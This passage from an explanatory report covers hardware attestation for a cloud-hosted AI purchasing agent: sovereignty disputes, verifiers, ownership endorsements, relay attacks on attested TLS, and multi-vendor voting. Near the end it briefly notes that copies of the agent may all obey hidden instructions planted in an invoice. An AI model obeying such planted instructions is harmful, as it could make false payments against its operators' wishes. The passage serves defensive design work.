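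ANSSI also doubts that the technology can resist targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. It points to a decade of successful attacks, and to cloud firmware and virtual TPMs that customers cannot inspect. No such platform had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for testing security products, and the scheme did not yet have a profile for one.

ANSSI also finds that confidential computing alone cannot meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud 3.2, the agency's certification for trusted clouds. That section covers protection from non-European law and, among other conditions, limits how much of a provider non-European shareholders may own. An American cloud provider therefore cannot resolve French concerns about the CLOUD Act just by encrypting its customers' memory.

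ANSSI still recommends confidential VMs as an additional layer of defence. Its other advice is more demanding:

- Customers who consider their cloud provider hostile should move to one they trust or use dedicated hardware in a controlled place.
- Customers who need protection from the host should attest everything in the TCB, including the provider's firmware, and release secrets only after that check.
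- Providers should offer open-source firmware, or at least let customers rebuild it and compare the result.

For the French company, this means keeping its broker outside the agent's cloud. ANSSI warns that an outage at either site would then stop the whole system. It also rejects the popular shortcut of bringing your own encryption key to the provider's key service, because customers must still trust the provider to use the key properly.

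On 17 November 2025, ANSSI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a joint statement on cloud sovereignty, which concerns dependence on foreign technology in general rather than attestation. According to ANSSI (2025), this dependence puts confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure at risk, and the agencies want common standards to reduce it. BSI president Claudia Plattner spoke of uninterrupted operation and control over data, and ANSSI director Vincent Strubel spoke of foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. heise online's *German-French Digital Summit* notes that the agencies promised to work together only "where possible".

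The qualification reflects a disagreement. Two weeks earlier, Germany had argued in a paper that EU law does not allow cybersecurity certification to judge foreign influence, as *Third-country influence in cloud certification scheme exceeds EU law, Germany says* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2025) reports. The French government insists, in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, that any AWS service seeking France's SecNumCloud qualification must meet its rules, including those on non-European law.

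BSI published its own criteria, called C3A, in April 2026. arc42's *C3A* describes them as non-binding and says they cover subjects including continued operation after outside support stops. In SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), BSI vice president Thomas Caspers says this includes suppliers disappearing at short notice. A provider that applied this seriously to confidential VMs would need a plan for losing Intel's or AMD's certificates. In heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, the European cloud association CISPE objects that C3A gives no protection from US law and entrenches dependence on the largest providers.

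France is stricter about who controls the cloud provider, but SecNumCloud's ownership limits do not apply to the maker of the processors. A fully French cloud can run on Intel servers, and its attestation reports would still depend on Intel's root of trust. In June 2026 the French and German governments agreed to develop a common method for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies, according to the *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) from Germany's digital ministry (BMDS). That method could cover chipmakers' roots of trust if the governments choose to include them.

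### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China and kept its performance within the US export limits of the time. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. *Who Governs the Machine?* identifies this agency as China's main regulator for internet content, cybersecurity and algorithms. The agency published no technical evidence, but it said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, and it cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking.

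NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, said the chips have no kill switches either, and argued that building them in would create a weakness that criminals and hostile states could exploit.

Attestation could not settle the argument, because it compares a GPU's firmware only with NVIDIA's own list. An independent examination of the firmware and silicon would have been more convincing, but NVIDIA's licence restricts such examinations.

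Commercial policy soon overtook the security dispute. In August the US government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities discouraged local firms from buying the chip, and NVIDIA reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent. China's regulator may have been sincerely concerned about security, but China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and its public statements do not show which mattered more.

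In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location and require exporters to report diverted chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers. A server at a known place sends an unpredictable number, which the chip signs and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes under 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without putting the signing key somewhere nearer. The method therefore needs the same kind of protected device key as attestation, and anyone who extracts that key can defeat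 both.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software to check a GPU's location, using the GPU's confidential computing features and the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA said the software could not shut a GPU down. Checking location is different from disabling a chip, but a government could combine the two by ordering NVIDIA to refuse attestation to GPUs in the wrong country. No published proposal requires exactly that, but the possibility makes China's suspicion easier to understand.

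### The US government's stake in Intel

On 22 August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would acquire 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. Part of it came from a programme called Secure Enclave, which funds chip manufacturing for the military and is unrelated to SGX enclaves.

The agreement gives the government no board seat, no right to govern Intel or obtain information from it, and no right to its signing keys. The government must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year option to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, which it can exercise only if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent.

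Informal influence is harder to measure. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The executive then met with Trump and kept his job. The government held no Intel shares at that point, so the pressure did not depend on them. The government also has the same legal powers over AMD and NVIDIA, although this agreement gave it no stake in either company.

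Governments have used ownership of a company to corrupt a security product before. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the Swiss firm Crypto AG in 1970 and sold other governments cipher machines that the two agencies could break, as The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. Their control was secret and complete, whereas the stake in Intel is a public minority holding with restricted votes. The stake's main effect is probably on foreign customers' confidence, and Intel warned investors that it could harm sales outside the United States.

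### Weaknesses that a government learns of first

A state with advance knowledge of a flaw may not need the vendor's help. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses that their models had found, having already told the US government about them. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

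This was reportedly a request, and there are good reasons for secrecy while defenders prepare. The NSA is responsible for protecting sensitive US networks, and on 2 December it publicly urged their operators to speed up the move to newer algorithms. But the agency also collects foreign intelligence, so it has an interest in using flaws as well as fixing them. Since September 2021, China has legally required suppliers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days.

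If a weakness let someone calculate Intel's root key, a government that knew about it early could forge attestation without ordering Intel to help. Nothing published about the December findings shows that they make this possible.

### When attestation makes secret access harder

The case for attestation is that it forces a government to involve more people. Without it, a cloud provider that receives a secret order can copy a customer's memory without the customer knowing. Attestation may mean that the provider also needs the chipmaker's help or a physical attack. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre argues in its brief *Confidential computing* (2025) that collusion between a cloud provider and a hardware supplier would be extremely difficult to carry out and even harder to keep secret. It recommends confidential computing for security-critical applications where the cost is reasonable.

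The argument is strongest when the chipmaker and the cloud provider answer to different governments and the customer runs its own broker. If the French company hosts its agent with a French provider on AMD hardware, the US government cannot get anyone into the data centre by giving AMD an order, and the French government cannot get AMD's signature by giving the provider one. The company can also save every report and compare measurements over time. A government that altered the firmware for thousands of customers would then run a considerable risk of one of them noticing.

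This argument is weaker for a single, targeted operation. A forged report can contain exactly the measurements the broker expects, leaving nothing unusual to find later. One government can give orders to both Intel and Google, and for AWS's Nitro attestation it would need to order only Amazon. Secrecy may also be easier than the Swiss agency suggests, because a few employees with access to an HSM could produce a false certificate without the rest of the company knowing.

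Attestation offers no such protection against a cut-off, and it gives governments another way to impose one. An ordinary server keeps working when its manufacturer stops answering requests, but a server whose customers require fresh attestation loses access to their secrets as the cached data expires. The French company could keep a second, manually approved way to pay its suppliers, but people would have to do the agent's work until the certificates were available again.

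## Independent verifiers and registries of hardware location

The French company may not want Intel, NVIDIA or a cloud provider to decide whether its purchasing agent is genuine. It has four main alternatives: Intel Trust Authority, which is at least separate from the cloud provider; Veraison, an open-source verifier; a verifier of its own; or a checking program on a blockchain, such as Automata's. Each option gives the decision to a different party, but that party still relies on certificates, revocation lists and firmware values from the chipmakers.

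### Who reaches the verdict

Intel Trust Authority suits a customer who distrusts the cloud provider more than the chipmaker. Intel checks the TDX report against its own certificates and patch data, and the customer writes a policy with the reference values for the agent's software. For the GPU, Intel normally sends the evidence to NVIDIA, verifies the signature on NVIDIA's verdict and copies that verdict into its own result. Intel strongly recommends that production customers attach an NVIDIA access key to their requests, because NVIDIA limits use without one.

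Intel now also offers a local GPU verifier, which evaluates the evidence without asking NVIDIA for a verdict, so an NVIDIA outage is less likely to interrupt a check. However, the verifier still needs the GPU's reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, and Intel is still improving the verifier's error handling.

Veraison, developed within the Confidential Computing Consortium, is software that anyone can run. Sokolov describes it as a widely used verifier that takes in evidence, endorsements and reference values and produces attestation results. A draft IETF vocabulary defines four grades for these results: affirming, warning, contraindicated, and none, which means the verifier asserts nothing. With a shared vocabulary, a relying party could apply one rule to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware without learning each maker's format.

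Operators of open-source verifiers have to load them with the chipmakers' data, which can be awkward. According to the IETF description of NVIDIA's manifest service, only one product, a network card, had reference values in the newer CoRIM format in April 2025. Its manifest lacked the field that identifies the product, so an adapter would have to make one up.

Sokolov also tested how an independent verifier could check an agent's records, using a TPM emulated in software and a small program standing in for Veraison. The emulated TPM signed a report that covered a hash of the agent's recorded action, a fresh nonce and a placeholder measurement of the model. The verifier accepted the valid case, flagged a changed model measurement, detected a replayed report, and rejected a forged action record attached to a genuine report. The protocol works, but no chipmaker vouched for the emulated TPM,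 so the experiment did not include a real verifier's dependence on a vendor.

#### Running a verifier

A company that runs its own verifier makes the decision itself. *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, sorts attestation services by who operates them. Its strictest policy, Provider-Independent, excludes results from cloud or vendor services. Customers can meet this policy for CPUs by checking reports directly against the chipmaker's certificates. MITRE finds that vendors plan to support direct checks for GPUs, but that these are not yet available on managed cloud services. If the French company applied the strictest policy to an agent on one of those services, it would have to do without GPU evidence.

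A service can save its users some of the work of verifying it. Lit Protocol, a network that manages cryptographic keys, supplies AMD's certificates for the chip along with the attestation report, so users don't have to contact AMD. AMD signed the certificates, so users can detect tampering if they got AMD's root certificate elsewhere. Lit Protocol builds its software on GitHub from public code and signs it through Sigstore, a signing service for open-source projects. Users can therefore trace the expected measurements back to published code, but they also rely on GitHub and Sigstore.

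Verification software also has flaws. After a security review, Phala changed its dstack toolkit to require several checks that it had left to users' policies. The changes included verifying the identity of Intel's Quoting Enclave. A verifier that skips this check can confirm that a program on a genuine Intel machine signed the report, but not that the program was Intel's. Phala's cloud customers did not have to do anything, but people who ran dstack themselves had to upgrade. A company with its own verifier needs somebody to watch for security notices.

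#### Checking on a blockchain

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Automata has deployed its programs for checking Intel reports on 11 production blockchains. The computers that maintain a blockchain repeat each check and must agree on the result, so Automata cannot secretly give one customer a different result.

A program on a blockchain cannot download anything from Intel's website, so somebody has to upload Intel's certificates, patch data and revocation lists and keep them current. Like the operator of any cache, that person could leave an old list in place until it expires.

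Blockchains such as Ethereum charge for computation in units called gas, which limits the reports that are practical to check on them. The Ritual engineer estimates that checking an Intel report takes 4 to 5 million units and an AWS Nitro report about 63 million, and considers Azure's combined evidence too complicated to check directly. zkVerify (2025) offers a cheaper method, in which somebody checks the report elsewhere and produces a short mathematical proof that the check was correct. zkVerify reports a saving of more than 90 percent compared with verifying such a proof on Ethereum.

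| Arrangement | Who reaches the verdict | Who supplies endorsements and revocation data | Who supplies reference values | Which dependence it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel, usually with NVIDIA for the GPU | Intel and NVIDIA | The customer for the agent, NVIDIA for the GPU | None on the chipmakers; it replaces the cloud provider's verifier |
| Veraison, run by a third party | Whoever runs it | The chipmakers | The chipmakers for firmware, the start-up or an auditor for the agent | Online services: no live verdict from a chipmaker |
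| The relying party's own verifier | The relying party | The chipmakers, often through saved copies | The same parties as for Veraison | Online services: most live requests, until saved data expires |
| Automata's on-chain program | The blockchain's computers | Intel, through whoever uploads the data | The application's developer | Online services: no live verdict from Intel |

None of these arrangements reduces reliance on the vendors' keys, chips or firmware. Open-source verifiers slightly reduce dependence on continued support, because other developers could take over a verifier such as Veraison if its current maintainers stopped, whereas nobody could replace Intel's EPID service. Those developers still could not replace Intel's patch data.

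### Several verifiers and one forged report

A company that doesn't fully trust any single verifier could require several to agree. Suppose it uses three and accepts a report if at least two approve. If each wrongly approves one bad report in 100, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. The federation also protects the company if somebody bribes or hacks one of the three.

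The calculation fails for a report that a thief has signed with a genuine key. A verifier's verdict depends only on its inputs:

verdict = V(report, vendor certificates, revocation data, reference values, policy)

If the thief writes the approved measurements into the report and the vendor has not revoked the key, all three verifiers will approve the report because every input looks right. The verifiers are working correctly, so adding more of them would not change the result.

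This happened when Automata's test deployment accepted the Intel report forged for TEE.fail. A blockchain is already a kind of federation, since many computers repeat each check, but the forged report's signature was valid, so each check would give the same result. The Ritual engineer notes that several projects using Automata's checks had added their own admission rules, such as lists of approved software or network addresses.

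Using several verifiers can help once the vendor revokes the key, but the benefit depends on the voting rule. After Intel revoked the key behind TEE.fail's fake reports, a verifier with the updated revocation list would have rejected them, but under a two-out-of-three rule, two verifiers with older lists could have outvoted it. If a company lets any one verifier block a report, it benefits from the newest list, but checks become less reliable because all three verifiers must be available. If each is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three are available 99.7 percent of the time.

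### Platform Ownership Endorsements

To catch a forgery before the vendor knows about the theft, the broker needs evidence that the thief cannot produce with the stolen key. A custody endorsement might provide it. The large clouds already sign or publish statements about their own machines, but Flashbots points out that these do not cover bare-metal servers, which customers rent whole, without the provider's virtualization software. The gap also affects organisations outside blockchain. For example, several health institutes might train a model together on patient data while separate firms run the VM, manage the host and own the hardware.

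Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define the format. It works as follows:

1. The owner reads the machine's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), a number that also appears in its PCK certificate.
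2. The owner, or somebody acting for it, signs a statement with the PIID, the owner's name and the dates between which the statement is valid. The name should preferably be an internet domain that the owner controls.
3. The customer's broker checks the attestation report in the usual way, then verifies the signature and dates on the POE.
4. The broker compares the PIID in the POE with the one in the machine's evidence. They must match exactly.
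5. The broker's own policy determines whether it trusts this owner and this signer.

Suppose a thief extracts the PCK from a second-hand server. Intel's certificate for that key contains the server's PIID, which no reputable owner has endorsed, so a broker that requires a POE will reject any report the thief forges with the key. The thief cannot substitute the PIID of a well-guarded server, because changing the certificate would invalidate Intel's signature.

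But anyone who controls Intel's certificate-signing key can make that substitution. They could issue a false PCK certificate containing the PIID of a server in a guarded data centre, and the owner's genuine endorsement would match it. A POE therefore helps against the theft of one machine's key but not against a government compelling Intel to sign.

#### Withdrawing an endorsement

The format has no way to revoke a single POE, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the signer chooses otherwise. If a hosting company endorses a server in 2026 and sells it in 2028, the endorsement remains valid until 2031. Bronk and colleagues recommend an SGX factory reset when a machine changes hands, so that the old POE no longer matches it.

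A key that somebody copied before the reset would still match the old POE. Unless Intel revokes that key's certificate, the signer can only respond by revoking its own signing certificate, which also cancels every other POE issued under it. Bronk and colleagues suggest using a separate intermediate certificate for each fleet, customer or batch to limit the disruption. They also advise short validity periods, perhaps with a renewal at each Intel TCB recovery. A one-year limit would be a sensible start for servers that hold payment credentials.

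A POE identifies a machine's owner but doesn't give its address or describe the locks, guards or staff around it. Anyone who receives the POE can also recognise that machine in other attestation reports, so owners may hesitate to publish POEs for their whole fleet.

#### The state of POE adoption

The Ritual engineer said POE was blocked because Intel had not released the tools. Intel has since released them. Benny_Intel announced the first version, which only extracted machine identifiers, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's support forum. By July 2026, according to Bronk and colleagues, Intel's open-source tools could also create, sign and evaluate endorsements. The endorsement format is still a draft.

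Adoption seems to lag behind the tools, and Google has its own registry of TDX hosts instead. POE would be more useful to smaller hosting companies such as OVH and OpenMetal, which had no custody endorsement of their own when the Ritual engineer surveyed them.

### Endorsements beyond Intel

POE covers only Intel's SGX and TDX. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar scheme that also covers AMD and Arm. An organisation runs its own certificate authority and issues a certificate for each machine's chip identifier. The scheme uses that identifier instead of the attestation key because the key changes with every firmware update. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

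The prototype added about 5 milliseconds to checking Intel reports. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. On AMD, the broker should take the identifier from AMD's certificate rather than from the report, because a thief with the signing key can write anything in the report's identifier field.

A customer who reaches a confidential VM only over the network cannot tell where it runs, or whether somebody is relaying its attestation from another place. The research paper *Proof of Cloud* addresses this with Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds a second signing chip. The processor's attestation report authenticates a key in a virtual TPM on the host. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's identity, which shows that the machine is in its fleet. Some versions also require a report from a physical TPM in the server.

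This design could resist some attacks that defeat POE. An attacker who could issue false Intel certificates would still need TPM evidence that the cloud provider had endorsed. The attacker might try to use evidence from a rented machine, so the security depends on how firmly the design ties the two reports together.

*TEE Anchor* objects that TPMs have their own flaws, including vulnerability to TPM-Fail, an attack that does not require physical access. It also cites delays of about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM's report and 300 for a virtual one. Such a delay would matter for a service that checks every connection, but hardly matters for a broker that releases a credential once a day.

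### The Proof of Cloud alliance

Owners and cloud providers cannot always be relied on to vouch for themselves, so the Proof of Cloud alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, sends people to inspect the machines. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists the members as iExec, Secret Network, Phala, Automata, Primus, Nillion, zkP2P, Oasis, Flashbots, zkVerify and Aleph Cloud. Most of them build blockchain services, and several run on the kind of hardware the alliance inspects.

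Members held their first official ceremony at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference, in 2025. zkVerify reports that the members attested five machines at two hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb, and planned to add a sixth. Participants used prewritten scripts, sent the machines random challenges, verified the TDX reports live and compared hashes of the results. Several members check and sign each registry entry, so a dishonest member cannot add a machine alone.

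The alliance plans three levels of assurance:

| Level | Evidence | Status in the Ritual engineer's survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People confirm that a hosting company controls the machine | In use |
| 2 | TPM evidence, following the DCEA design | Planned |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | Planned |

The first level is slow because somebody has to confirm each processor. At five machines per ceremony, a hosting company with 10,000 servers would need 2,000 ceremonies. An inspection also covers only the day it takes place. A technician could install a DDRop device the following week, and the registry entry would stay the same until somebody noticed. Continuous monitoring would address this better than more frequent visits, if the alliance can make it work.

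The registry was incomplete when the Ritual engineer examined it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's charter promised a public log in which members could add entries but not delete them, yet outsiders had no way to query it. By September 2026, *TEE Anchor* had described software for fetching the lists of approved and revoked machines from a central database. New entries need a majority vote. The alliance says its members govern and maintain the database, so an outside customer has to trust their judgement and record-keeping.

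### The return of gatekeepers

| Scheme | Who signs | Machines covered | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POE | The owner, or somebody acting for it | Intel | Tools released, format still a draft |
| *TEE Anchor* | The organisation that manages the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Confidential VMs on hosts with a suitable TPM | Research proposal |
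| Proof of Cloud alliance | Several members, after a majority vote | Intel and AMD | Human inspection of small numbers of machines |

Each signer in the table can refuse a machine that has nothing wrong with it. Relying parties have a similar power under POE, because Intel's format does not define whose signatures count. A new hosting company can issue correct endorsements that no broker accepts. If brokers settle on a short list of familiar names, that list will probably include the large clouds but not the new company.

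Readers of the Ritual engineer's essay disputed whether this was progress. One asked if the argument came down to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker holds the machine, that the large providers' buildings prevent this, and that POE and the alliance would let other hosts do the same. The engineer conceded that government pressure on a provider remains a threat. Another reader argued that gatekeeping need not concentrate power, because a network whose existing members admit newcomers by a sound procedure may end up more varied than an open one, where a single attacker can register many machines.

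The second reader's point is fair, but it depends on the members wanting to admit competitors. Gatekeepers are a smaller problem for the French company because it already chooses its suppliers, and POE could give it more to choose from. OVH, which is French, has offered bare-metal TDX servers since 2024, so the company could get its evidence of custody from a firm outside the United States, although Intel would still certify the processor.

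### Connections that reach another machine

A correct verdict about a well-guarded machine is useful only if the customer is connected to that machine. Attested TLS combines Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, with an attestation report, so the customer can tell that the encrypted connection ends inside a TEE.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura describe how this link can fail. They found diversion attacks on two attested TLS protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard. If the start-up runs identical copies of the purchasing agent on two servers, the copies have the same measurements, so an attacker who controls one server may be able to divert to it a connection the customer meant for the other. The customer sees approved software and does not notice the switch.

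Sardar then worked with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet on relay attacks, in which the attacker sits between the customer and a genuine machine and reads their traffic. They found that several proposed standards and products already in use were vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products, and reports that none of seven methods for tying the attestation to the connection stopped a relay. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to Sardar, the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the problem.

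The IETF acknowledged both kinds of attack and has set up a working group on attested TLS, SEAT. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. Formal analysis uses mathematical methods to search a protocol for flaws, and the researchers used it to find the diversion attacks. Sardar and his colleagues propose sending the attestation after the TLS connection is established, and the formal analysis of that design is still under way. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes an alternative, TLSLatch, which ties attestation to information that the receiving machine holds for the current connection. Existing applications can use it unchanged.

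*TEE Anchor* argues that custody endorsements would also help. If a broker accepts only machines in guarded buildings, an attacker can divert a connection only to another guarded machine, where stealing secrets is much harder. For relay attacks, this relies on the assumption that the server's private key can leak only through physical access. That assumption is optimistic for an agent, because its code handles web pages, invoices and tools from strangers and may have an ordinary bug that exposes the key. The French company could reduce the risk further by checking the machine identifier on every connection and accepting only the servers it expects, but the start-up would then have to tell the company whenever the agent moved.

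## Requiring several vendors to agree, and open hardware

A broker that accepts only known machines in guarded buildings still relies on a single vendor's root of trust for each machine. The French company could spread this risk by having the start-up run three copies of the purchasing agent: one on Intel TDX, one on AMD SEV-SNP and one on an AWS server with Nitro attestation. The broker would keep the payment credential and pay a supplier only if at least two attested copies requested the same payment. This is stronger than having three verifiers check one report, because an attacker would need to forge reports under two roots of trust.

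### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a compromise that lets an attacker control or impersonate its copy of the agent. This figure is invented, like the others in this example. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two vendors fail is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percent. Now add a 2 percent chance of a single event that defeats all three vendors at once:

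0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 ≈ 0.027

The risk rises to 2.7 percent, and about three quarters of it comes from the shared event. A fourth vendor would help very little unless it was immune to that event.

By contrast, an attacker who wants a secret that all three copies hold, such as a customer database, needs to compromise only one copy. The chance that at least one vendor fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

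| Arrangement | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a 2% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 5% | 6.9% |
| Two of three copies must agree | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Each of three copies holds the secret | 14% | 16% |
| The secret is in three parts, and an attacker needs all of them | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Adding vendors makes it harder to falsify a result but easier to steal a secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the same distinction and notes that a single honest operator can reveal tampering if its output differs from the others'. The purchasing company could therefore stop a payment whenever any copy disagreed. An attacker would then have to defeat all three vendors to make a false payment, but only one to block honest payments.

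### Splitting a secret between vendors

Secret sharing avoids the 14 percent problem. To split the number 7421, a computer could pick 3150 and 8806 at random, then calculate a third share, 5465, so that the three shares add up to a number ending in 7421. Any two shares reveal nothing about the secret. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) similarly proposed dividing applications between different types of secure hardware, so that one flaw in Intel SGX, for example, would not compromise everything.

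The messaging service Signal has built such a system to help users who lose their phones recover their encryption keys with a PIN. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it divides trust among Intel SGX on Azure, AMD SEV-SNP on Google Cloud and Nitro on AWS. An attacker who defeats two of the three still cannot get past the limit on PIN guesses. Recovery takes about 365 milliseconds, and the servers cost $0.0025 per user per year. When the paper appeared, Signal had released an initial version to millions of users and was still deploying the full system.

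Recovery needs all three clouds, so an outage at any one stops it. The design also assumes that an attacker is unlikely to have working attacks on all three before Signal can replace the affected enclaves. That assumption is reasonable for flaws that vendors patch quickly, but less convincing for the weakness in Intel's and AMD's memory encryption, which firmware cannot remove.

Signal's enclaves only have to protect a key and help release it, whereas an agent has to compute with its data. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several servers compute on shares of the data without any of them seeing the whole, but it is very slow for language models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier systems that took five to eight minutes to produce one token, roughly a short word, with a 7-billion-parameter model. At five minutes per token, a 200-token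 decision about an invoice would take almost 17 hours. The same paper puts the overhead of a TEE below 7 percent.

GPUs reduce the delay, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made GPU-based MPC 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the best comparable system. Its security proof assumes that the two servers do not collude and that both follow the protocol, even if one tries to learn the secret. Attestation could help with the second assumption by showing that each server runs the agreed program. For the purchasing agent, leaving the credential with the broker and giving each copy only the invoice and the matching order is far more efficient.

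### Deciding whether two copies agree

Honest copies of an agent can give different answers because computers round numbers as they add them. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip and its software. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing only the software that runs a model could change its output as early as the twelfth token.

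*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by fixing the order of addition in a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. The layers' outputs then matched bit for bit on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The researchers did not test another maker's chips, and their method leaves other parts of the model unchanged. They also found a more ordinary cause of disagreement in one model, whose standard prompt includes the date. When test runs continued past midnight, the new date changed the model's answers to as many as 37.6 percent of the prompts.

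A company could also check an agent's answer by recomputing it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the exact results of several NVIDIA GPUs. The emulator requires the GPU model, the software versions and the number of requests the GPU processed together. A company could run it on an Intel or AMD processor to check an NVIDIA GPU's work, although the checking machine would need access to the agent's prompt.

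Approximate comparison works across a wider range of hardware. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared a model's internal values on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and could distinguish a normal run from one with a lower-precision model. But tolerating differences between honest runs can also let a dishonest operator make small changes undetected. When *DiFR* (2025) widened its reference data to cover more hardware and configurations, it could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are.

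The purchasing company can avoid most of this difficulty by comparing payments instead of text. Its broker would check that the supplier, account, amount and invoice number match, and ignore how each copy explained its decision. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy independently makes an unusual decision on 3 percent of invoices. If all three copies must agree, a person will have to review about 9 percent of invoices. If two of the three are enough, that falls to about 0.3 percent. Neither rule helps much against an invoice with hidden instructions, since the copies run the same model and may all obey them.

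### How independent the vendors are

The vendors have much in common. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the cores of AMD's server processors and NVIDIA's H100, though Intel manufactures its own Xeons. Attacks on the memory connection work against both Intel and AMD, so a technician could use similar equipment on two of the agent's three machines. The US government can give orders to Intel, AMD and AWS. For a customer worried about governments, 2 percent may therefore be too low an estimate of the chance of a shared failure.

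A Chinese vendor with its own root, such as Huawei Cloud, would make the vote more politically independent. Huawei could not approve a payment alone, so the French company could give it one vote in three without trusting it much. But the company would have to trust Huawei with every invoice that Huawei's copy of the agent read.

GPUs are a bigger obstacle. The confidential GPU machines that Azure and Google Cloud rent out use NVIDIA chips, as do research systems such as Omega and PAL*M. If all three copies of the agent use NVIDIA GPUs, and NVIDIA also has a 5 percent chance of compromise, the two-of-three rule fails with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.007, or about 5.7 percent, even without any other shared failure. This is better than the 9.75 percent for one machine that depends on both a processor vendor and NVIDIA, but it loses most of the benefit of using three processor vendors.

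One alternative is Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project that runs models on people's Apple Macs and uses Apple's device attestation. The Ritual engineer points out that macOS, not memory encryption, protects the data from the Mac's owner, and compares the strength of this protection to that of a hardened Linux container. It may be enough for a vote on a payment, but it is weak protection for a customer's secret data.

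Using several vendors also costs more and takes more work, because the start-up has to rent three servers and maintain three sets of measurements and verification rules. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) identified incompatible proprietary designs as a major barrier to such systems. Common report formats have since reduced the work somewhat. In return, a two-of-three rule lets the agent keep operating if one vendor has an outage or withdraws a product.

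### Evidence from notarised web sessions

Many agents do not run their own model. A start-up's server only assembles prompts, sends them to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and passes on the answers. The user then needs proof that the answers came from the provider and that the start-up did not alter them, and providing that proof does not require a TEE.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), that combines several kinds of proof. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each one. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identity. To check a decision, the user verifies a proof for every step and confirms that the steps fit together. An attacker who can defeat any one component's proof can undermine the result.

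For secret requests to a model provider, the researchers favour notarised web sessions, which they call Web Proofs:

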